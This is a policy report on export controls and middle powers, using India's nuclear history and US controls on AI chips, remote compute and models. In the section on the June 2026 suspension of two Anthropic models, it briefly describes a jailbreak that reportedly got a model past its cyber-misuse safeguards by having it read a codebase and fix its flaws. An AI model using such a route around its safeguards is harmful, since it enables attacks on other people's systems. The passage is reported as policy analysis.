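# How middle powers may respond to export controls on AI chips and models: the evidence from India

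## Export controls, middle powers and India's nuclear history in outline

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or know-how to buyers abroad. When only a few states can supply a powerful technology, their export controls determine much of what other countries can build. This report examines how countries outside that group respond when they have engineers and money of their own. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question current again. The United States decides which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 it showed that it can also withdraw AI models from foreign users. India has faced the same question since the 1970s over nuclear reactors, rockets and supercomputers, so its record may help answer it.

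The problem is older than that, and the United States was once subject to such controls itself. In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen goods. Several prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get round the bans and build up manufacturing at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

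### How an export control works

The American export control system matters most for AI chips, and its parts are typical of such systems. It starts with a list of controlled items. The Department of Commerce licenses dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses munitions and the Treasury administers sanctions.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases licence requirements on the item, its destination, its end user and its end use, so an item's place on the list does not by itself determine whether an exporter needs a licence. A machine tool may go to one buyer freely and to another only with permission. The destination is not always the deciding factor. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* reports that guidance of May 2026 applies the AI chip rule to subsidiaries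 of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere.

Officials judge each exporter's application under a stated policy, which may be as strict as a "presumption of denial". That policy can change quickly. In January 2026 the US government moved some advanced chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for exporters who meet security and other conditions, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

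Permission to export usually comes with end-use conditions. Governments that coordinate their missile exports, for example, ask a buyer to promise to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to transfer it, or any replica or derivative, without consent. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes both pledges.

Re-export rules extend the control to later sales. The American version covers a foreign product once controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for certain countries, according to BIS. If a firm in a third country assembles a $100,000 server with $30,000 of controlled American parts, US rules cover its resale even if no American company is involved, and the seller has to check whether the new buyer needs a licence.

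Commerce, State and the Treasury enforce their own rules through administrative penalties, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security pursue criminal cases. A firm can be penalised even if it never moves anything across a border. JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* describes deliveries inside China to the chipmaker SMIC. BIS alleged that Exyte's Chinese company knew who the end user was but did not realise that deliveries by local distributors needed an American licence.

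A buyer blocked by a control of this kind may find the same thing elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service points out that controls on items with foreign sources may both fail and put American firms at a disadvantage. The United States recognized this problem by 1949, when it and its European allies set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate restrictions on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export control law the same year. Since then, the most important controls have tended to come from groups of supplier states, which are countries whose firms make a controlled technology and whose governments decide who may receive it.

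### Middle powers in AI, and the choice of India

In AI, a middle power is a country with economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no developer of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. This definition follows Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sets the frontier threshold at a training run of about 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in a Californian law. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing power put both below the threshold in July 2026.

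Some writers on AI reserve the term "middle power" for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, but Schwab and colleagues define it by a country's position, because countries such as Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria are writing consequential AI rules without being among the richest. These countries must all govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. India fits that description well, because it has an enormous market but no developer at the frontier.

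India is also useful as evidence because it has experience of both being subject to export controls and taking part in them. It was a target of technology controls for decades. It now belongs to three of the four main international export control groups and has applied to join the fourth, as Konark Bhandari of the research centre Carnegie India explains. In *Export Controls*, Bhandari also stresses India's firm commitment to "strategic autonomy", its long-standing preference for making its own foreign policy decisions. India belongs to the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include Russia and China.

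India is also an unusual case. It began serious nuclear work in 1954, two decades before suppliers organised to restrict its access, so it already had laboratories and trained people when the restrictions came. It stayed outside the main nuclear treaty, which most middle powers joined, and it built the bomb. Few countries have as large a domestic market or scientific workforce. Where India struggled to replace a foreign technology, a smaller country would therefore probably have struggled more, but India's successes may be little guide to what other countries could do.

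### The nuclear rules that India faced

The system begins with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Changing this rule would take an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state can veto.

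Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others to make them. The other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and all undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. India never signed the treaty. It had no device in 1967 and did not test one until 1974, so it could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

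The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In a non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the treaty, full-scope safeguards cover all the material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. For sales to a country outside the treaty, Article III required safeguards only on the nuclear material connected with the sale. A country in India's position could therefore buy a reactor, admit inspectors to it and keep them out of its other nuclear facilities.

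On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". According to the Nuclear Museum, the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada agreed to provide in 1955 and that started up in July 1960. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as weak.

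The suppliers did have India's word. The agreement with Canada required India to use the reactor and its products for peaceful purposes only, and Abraham and Ramana argue that India called the explosion "peaceful" to try to reconcile the test with that promise. They add that a "peaceful" nuclear explosive is technically no different from a weapon. Even so, the idea of a peaceful explosion was respectable at the time. Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear-weapon states a share in the benefits of such explosions, though under international supervision and with devices that others would provide. Washington had already rejected India's interpretation in 1970, when it warned New Delhi that it could not tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. The State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable sent on the day of the test, recounts that warning and India's 1956 pledge on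 the heavy water.

The test led directly to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets common rules for nuclear exports by consensus. According to the NSG's *Why was the NSG created?*, a committee of NPT exporters had already drawn up a list of items in the early 1970s that could be supplied only if buyers ruled out explosive use, accepted IAEA safeguards, and applied the same terms to any re-export. But the list left out the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, did not belong to the committee.

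The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the negotiations that came next. Kissinger, then Secretary of State, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states over a large public conference. The group's founders were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. French officials worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

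The seven agreed their first guidelines in 1975. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed over full-scope safeguards, among other things, and resumed only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. In 1992, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own chronology, it added a list of dual-use items and adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. To buy nuclear items, a state that the NPT did not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state now had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, which India would not accept. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the requirement for dual-use items covers only the facility or activity that receives the import.

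Three other groups cover the rest of the field:

- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries formed in 1987, controls missiles, rockets and drones and the technology for making them. The strictest rules apply to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Space launch vehicles are among them, and the MTCR applies a strong presumption of denial to their export whatever the purpose.
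- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, controls conventional arms and a broad list of dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's categories include electronics and computers, which makes it the closest of the older groups to AI hardware.
- The Australia Group controls materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

None of these groups, including the NSG, is based on a treaty. Members write the shared lists into their own law and decide on each licence themselves. They admit new members by consensus, so one government can keep an applicant out. WorldECR's *India joins the Australia Group* (2018) notes that India encountered this problem at the NSG in June 2016. Membership also does not guarantee supply. The MTCR's members have stated that belonging to it does not entitle a country to another member's technology.

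The dates for India's later dealings with the groups come from the groups' own notices: the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), an MTCR announcement (2016), the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017) and an Australia Group press release (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May 1974 | India carries out its first nuclear test |
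| March 1978 | The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act makes full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states |
| May 1992 | The United States imposes sanctions on India's space agency over its purchase of Russian rocket engine technology |
| May 1998 | India tests nuclear weapons; the United States and other countries impose sanctions |
| 6 September 2008 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group agrees to allow civil nuclear trade with India, a waiver of its full-scope safeguards rule |
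| 27 June 2016 | India becomes the 35th member of the MTCR |
| 8 December 2017 | India becomes the 42nd participating state of the Wassenaar Arrangement |
| 19 January 2018 | India becomes the 43rd member of the Australia Group |

### Four responses

A country that faces controls like these has four broad responses open to it.

Accommodation means accepting a control regime's terms in return for access, status or membership. Before the 2008 waiver, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and align its export rules with the NSG's. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists these commitments alongside the trade they made possible.

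Protest means contesting the rules themselves, usually as discriminatory. It takes little effort and does not by itself secure a reactor or chip, but it can influence what a supplier is willing to demand. France's concern that the suppliers would look like a cartel helped to keep full-scope safeguards out of the NSG's first guidelines.

A country can also turn to other suppliers. When Canada stopped sending reactor fuel and equipment after India's 1974 test, the Soviet Union filled the gap. Smuggling is the illicit form of the same response. Arindam Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, describes the use of shell companies and intermediaries to smuggle goods, and warns in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that such routes may work for a time but are a poor basis for long-term supply.

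The last response is indigenous development, which means building a domestic version of the restricted technology. American officials knew from the start that their controls had limits here. George Vest, the assistant secretary of state who had helped to found the NSG, wrote in an assessment of the 1975 guidelines that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" weapons development. According to Goswami, a country's success depends on how complex the technology is, what expertise is available and how soon the country needs the result.

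A state can pursue several of these at once, and India usually has. It belongs to three export control groups and is still seeking to join the fourth. It has stayed out of the American-led coalition that restricts exports to Russia, preferring regimes that do not single out a country. According to Bhandari, it has also had an incentive scheme of roughly $10 billion for domestic semiconductor manufacturing since December 2021.

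## How the United States controls AI chips and models

American controls on AI chips began as a policy towards China. In October 2022 BIS introduced licence requirements for advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened these requirements a year later. By then BIS also required a licence to export advanced chips to other countries that it listed over national security, missile technology or a US arms embargo, unless they also belonged to its groups of close partners. Exporters therefore needed licences for Saudi Arabia and Vietnam but not for India. BIS (2026) dates the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China to 2023 as well.

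### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to all destinations. The new rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), relaxed the requirement for the countries and companies that Washington trusted most. In effect, it sorted countries into three tiers.

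| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | A licence exception, with no national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Singapore and Poland | A national cap, with separate routes for small orders and approved data centre operators |
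| Bottom | China, Macau, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licences close to unobtainable |

India's place in the middle tier was awkward because the other three members of the Quad were in the top tier. BIS had also put India in one of its groups of close partners in 2018. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* describes how this allowed licence-free exports to Indian government agencies. But BIS drew up a new list for AI chips, and India's standing under the older rules did not carry over.

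The caps limited total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In 2024, the American company xAI installed roughly twice that number at one site in Memphis.

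A middle-tier country could get more than its cap in several ways. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit for these as 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with Washington. Data centre operators could also apply for approval as "validated end users", and King & Spalding describes two versions of this status. The national version let a company build in one named country, up to a ceiling. The universal version let a company from the United States or a top-tier country build in most of the world under a single authorisation.

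An American cloud firm with universal status had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25 percent in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. A firm with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed at most 70,000 in India. Firms with universal status also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

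The framework's other new measure was a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable. The threshold was meant to rise as open models improved, since there is little point in guarding a closed model that is weaker than one anybody can download. The control covered only copies of the weights, so a customer in Bengaluru could still send questions to a model running on a server in Virginia.

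Almost none of this took effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that exporters did not have to comply with most of the framework until 15 May 2025. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. In its own announcement, the Commerce Department objected to the burden on American companies and the diplomatic harm of giving dozens of countries second-tier status. The department thus publicly accepted those countries' argument, but Nvidia and the cloud companies were objecting at the same time, and it is hard to tell whose complaints mattered more.

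The reversal left middle-tier countries without settled rules to plan around. BIS promised a replacement without saying what it would contain, and the old text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, according to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts of the old text were still valid.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next important control on other countries' access to AI applied to models rather than chips. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic was selling access to two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had built safeguards into Fable 5 to stop people from using it for purposes such as cyberattacks. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total looking for ways round those safeguards.

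On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government requiring it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

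The wording about foreign nationals comes from a long-standing rule in American export law. An export normally means sending something across a border, but the law also counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has made a "deemed export" to India and may need a licence. Employers usually comply by keeping certain staff off certain projects. If the same principle were applied to a chatbot, the company would need to know the nationality of every user.

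Anthropic probably took the models offline for Americans too because it would have struggled to check all its users' nationalities in one evening. Its statement gives the reason only as ensuring compliance, but also mentions that the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

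It was also a change of legal approach. For years BIS had held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreign users of Fable 5 downloaded nothing, yet the government treated their access as something it could license or forbid.

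Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood the problem to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks, and that the government also cited a risk that the models would be diverted to users who should not have them. If a jailbreak did unlock the model's full ability to find software flaws, a hostile state could use that ability to break into other people's systems, and the government would have had good reason to act before the method spread.

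Anthropic denied that the finding was that serious. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that applied the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

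This description of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back on sale. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports of either model, including deemed exports. The controls had lasted 18 days. This quick reversal fits Anthropic's view that the controls were a misunderstanding, but it would also fit a government that had used the time to obtain changes it wanted.

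MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 would return gradually and that Mythos 5 was cleared for release to American organisations. The letter had removed the licence requirement for both models, so foreign customers of Mythos 5 seem to have faced no formal export control while still having no assurance of access.

Middle powers may be troubled most by how little their standing with Washington mattered in this episode. Unlike the chip rules, the June directive did not distinguish between allies, other countries and adversaries. A British user lost access on the same terms as a Chinese one, although a British government institute had helped to test the model. In India, the directive set off a debate about dependence on American models.

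### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect on 19 November even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" wherever older rules use "artificial intelligence".

In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said this was unprecedented in their experience. Foreign governments that spent years getting to know the officials at BIS may find that officials outside the bureau now make the decisions.

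The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without breaking American law. Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

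According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content is not available, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by buying servers assembled elsewhere. The rule still applies after chips are sold, so a data centre that bought them for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese company. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

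The rule also restores the older licence requirements for BIS's listed country groups. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. None of the five is under an American arms embargo.

Companies based in the United States, or whose parent is, are exempt from the licence requirement as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud firm can equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule had limited how much American firms could build in a country like Malaysia. The new rule gives American firms an advantage over local owners, which makes it easier for such a country to host AI hardware than to control it.

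The rule also affects countries that want to design their own chips. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that certain designs are for AI data centres, and so subject to control, unless the customer can show otherwise. BIS has now given designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to show this. A Brazilian start-up that sends its design to a factory in Taiwan could face American restrictions before it has a product.

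BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Penalties may include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The five countries can hardly appeal to consistency, because American policy on China itself had softened in the same year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100.

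Within ten days, sellers of Nvidia chips were warning smaller cloud providers not to rent capacity to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). Some of these providers may turn away Chinese business that the rule permits, since refusing all Chinese customers is the safest course for a small firm.

### India's status under the November rule

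The rule's licence requirements by destination cover only the five named countries and the restricted country groups. India is not one of the five, and as of August 2026 it was not in any of the restricted groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups. An Indian company with no Chinese parent can therefore import advanced AI chips with no national cap and no licence requirement based on its location.

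This was not always India's position. BIS had kept it in the groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological concerns until January 2011.

Two parts of the rule still matter to India. An Indian data centre, like any other, needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned customers, even on chips it bought years ago. And the Secretary of Commerce can add "any additional country" to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The text sets out no vote or notice period for the country concerned. India therefore has better access than it would have had under the Diffusion Rule, but no assured supply. Between January 2025 and November 2026 Washington put India under a cap, suspended the cap and then abolished it, and India's own conduct had little to do with these decisions.

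### How quickly each kind of access can end

The United States can restrict hardware sales, remote compute or access to models. For a country that depends on these, the practical difference between the restrictions is how much time it would have to adjust.

The United States can stop chip sales within days. BIS filed the November rule on a Monday and it was in force by Thursday, with a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. Chips that a country has already installed keep working, so a halt mainly withholds chips it does not yet have. The country's position worsens gradually as its hardware ages and competitors buy newer generations, and its government would probably have a few years to find another supplier or improve its own designs.

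Renting remote compute gives less protection than owning hardware, because the provider can end the service when the law requires it. The 90 days in the November rule are the best available guide to how much notice a customer would get. Officials set that period for Chinese-owned customers, so they might give a friendly country longer, but they could also choose a shorter period. A customer that has kept copies of its data and its own models can move them to another data centre if it can find enough spare chips to rent, which in 2026 could take much longer than three months.

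Access to a closed model can end the same day the government orders it. Anthropic's customers had no notice on 12 June, and they had neither chips nor weights to fall back on. A business could switch to a different model, but if that model is also American, it could be subject to the same kind of order. Only those who had already downloaded an open-weight model could be sure of keeping it. This is a full cut-off, because it removes something that hospitals, banks or ministries may already have built into their work. It is also the easiest of the three for a supplier to reverse. Anthropic could start restoring Fable 5 as soon as Lutnick's letter arrived, whereas a country that has missed two years of chip deliveries cannot make them up in a week.

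## When supply is cut off: India's reactor fuel and the demand for guarantees

A cut-off usually leaves a country worse off than denial, the refusal to supply a technology in the first place, because its equipment, staff and customers already depend on the technology. India had a cut-off long before June 2026, at the Tarapur nuclear power station north of Mumbai. The United States had agreed to fuel the station until 1993, but its deliveries ended in 1980.

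Tarapur's two American-designed reactors run on slightly enriched uranium. India's other nuclear power stations used natural uranium, which the country could supply itself, as Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Nuclear Fuel for Atomic Power Stations*, 1982). Tarapur was therefore the only Indian power station that a foreign government could stop by withholding uranium.

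### The promise of 1963

The two governments signed their agreement on 8 August 1963. Its text appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of US congressional hearings. India would build a station of about 380 megawatts, and the American aid agency would lend up to $80 million for it. The US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress this would be its first agreement to assure a foreign operator of long-term fuel supply. The commission hoped such assurances would encourage other countries to build reactors that needed enriched uranium.

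Article II committed the Commission to sell India all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. The agreement ran for 30 years, to cover construction and about 25 years of operation. In return, India promised to run the station only on American fuel and material produced from it, which ruled out a second supplier. India also could not build up a large stockpile, because it was allowed to hold little more than one full load plus whatever the station needed to run continuously.

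India accepted safeguards at Tarapur, and the IAEA took over administering them in 1971. The United States could suspend or end the agreement if India broke the safeguards or its promise of peaceful use and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. Either country could also withdraw if the two could not agree on how to hand inspections over to the IAEA. In that case, the United States had to give India enough notice to arrange another source of power.

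None of these clauses let Washington stop supply on the grounds that India kept other facilities closed to inspectors. Article V made exports of other equipment subject to American laws and licence requirements. Article II had no such wording for fuel, although it left delivery terms to a later contract.

### The 1978 Act and the last shipments

American fuel continued to reach Tarapur after India's 1974 test, but more slowly. In the Indian Parliament's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), P. V. Narasimha Rao, then India's foreign minister, blamed the slowdown on changes in American procedures since 1975.

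The larger change came on 10 March 1978, when the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* became law. Its full-scope safeguards condition covered fuel as well as reactors, so it threatened Tarapur's fuel supply. The Act also made any later nuclear explosion by a non-nuclear-weapon state a reason to end exports, but did not apply that rule to India's 1974 test.

Congress allowed time for adjustment. The full-scope safeguards condition applied to export applications filed more than 18 months after the Act's passage, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave at least 24 months after passage. The Act also promised a reliable supply of fuel to countries with policies to prevent proliferation, and told the president to propose a uranium stockpile to protect them against interruptions. India had already refused the terms attached to this offer.

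The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, issued the export licences. If it could not approve one, the president could authorise the export by executive order, and Congress then had 60 days in session to block it by a vote of both houses. Within seven weeks of the Act, President Jimmy Carter used this power to authorise a fuel export to Tarapur, and he notified Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (Carter, 1978).

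India's next two applications, together covering almost 40 tonnes of fuel, caused a much bigger fight. India had filed both before the September 1979 deadline, but no fuel had left by March 1980. The State Department argued that the old terms still applied because the first shipments had reasonably been planned to take place before the deadline. The NRC disagreed and decided in May 1980 that it could not issue the licences. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the vote was unanimous and would make congressional approval harder to get.

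Carter authorised the exports anyway. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he shared the critics' concern about India's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards, but argued that withholding the exports would make matters worse. India could claim that the United States had broken the agreement, and that India was therefore free to reprocess the American fuel it already had. Reprocessing used fuel separates out plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Carter also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

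The House of Representatives voted against Carter by 298 to 98. On 24 September 1980 the Senate let the exports go ahead by 48 votes to 46, after he telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes. Congress would have blocked the fuel if two senators had changed sides.

India received only one of the two shipments. Rao told parliament in April 1981 that the second had still not arrived, and that the Carter administration had assured Congress that later exports would have to meet the 1978 conditions. India had formally asked Washington to guarantee uninterrupted fuel for the rest of the agreement. Washington formally replied that the agreement made any such assurance unnecessary, but American officials informally indicated that more fuel would be hard to obtain. That April they suggested ending the agreement by mutual consent.

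### Whether Washington broke its promise

India considered this a breach of contract. Rao argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty. The agreement's text supports him well, because it listed the grounds for ending supply and full-scope safeguards were not among them. International law also generally favours India's position, since a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse failing to carry out a treaty.

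In Washington, opponents of the shipments argued that India had exploded a nuclear device and rejected international inspections since the 1963 agreement, and that further supply would encourage other countries to do the same. The senators who examined the agreement had considered safeguards against military use essential, and would probably have demanded broader ones if they had foreseen the test. Congress had also given India two years to adapt.

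India had the stronger argument about what the agreement said, but this could not get it any fuel, because American officials had to obey the later Act whether or not it broke an earlier promise. Carter had tried to avoid the problem by treating the two shipments as covered by the old terms, but that option was no longer open for later orders.

Some members of India's parliament wanted to abandon the agreement. Rao refused, because parts of it still benefited India and he did not want to be the one to break it. In the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the opposition member Piloo Mody calls this insistence "somewhat childish" and urges the government to arrange supplies at home.

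### Replacement fuel from France and Russia

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the rest of the 1963 agreement unchanged. The 1978 Act did not bind France, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet require full-scope safeguards. India would get fuel without opening more facilities to inspectors, and the United States could obey its own law and still keep the existing safeguards at Tarapur.

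In the talks, France accepted that India could reprocess the fuel but wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, as the United States had. Rao told parliament that India would not agree. India and the United States amended their agreement on 30 November 1982, according to the United Nations' treaty record, and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

France supplied India with uranium for ten years. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some Indian officials dismissed the French decision to stop as a ploy to make India sign the NPT. Kanavi's *Fuel for Controversy* (1993) attributes the decision to France's new demand for full-scope safeguards, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted the year before. By then India was making the fuel rods itself, but it would still need foreign uranium for them.

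Russia later agreed to supply fuel for Tarapur. In February 2001 the State Department expressed "regret" at what it considered a violation of Russia's commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the Arms Control Association. The dispute returned in 2006, when Tarapur was close to shutting down for lack of fuel. Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) cites Indian officials who said they had asked the United States first. They defended the Russian supply under a nuclear safety exception in the group's guidelines. Russia had promised 60 tonnes, and the first 20 to 25 tonnes had arrived by early April, according to Rediff's *India receives Russian enriched uranium* (2006). Russia was still supplying the station in 2019, when it sent India more than 50 tonnes of fuel pellets, according to NucNet's *Russia completes final shipment of uranium fuel pellets for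 BWRs* (2019).

### What the cut-off achieved

The 1978 Act was meant to bring countries like India under full-scope safeguards. The cut-off failed to achieve this with India, which never accepted the safeguards and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

In October 1982 a member of parliament put Tarapur's output at 40 to 50 percent of capacity, and an Indian editorial of the time, *Making A Mess*, also described the station as running far below full capacity. This was probably partly to save fuel. But Tarapur was a single station, and the government could tolerate low output there more easily than inspectors at all its nuclear facilities. If every Indian reactor had needed American uranium, the pressure to accept inspectors would have been much greater.

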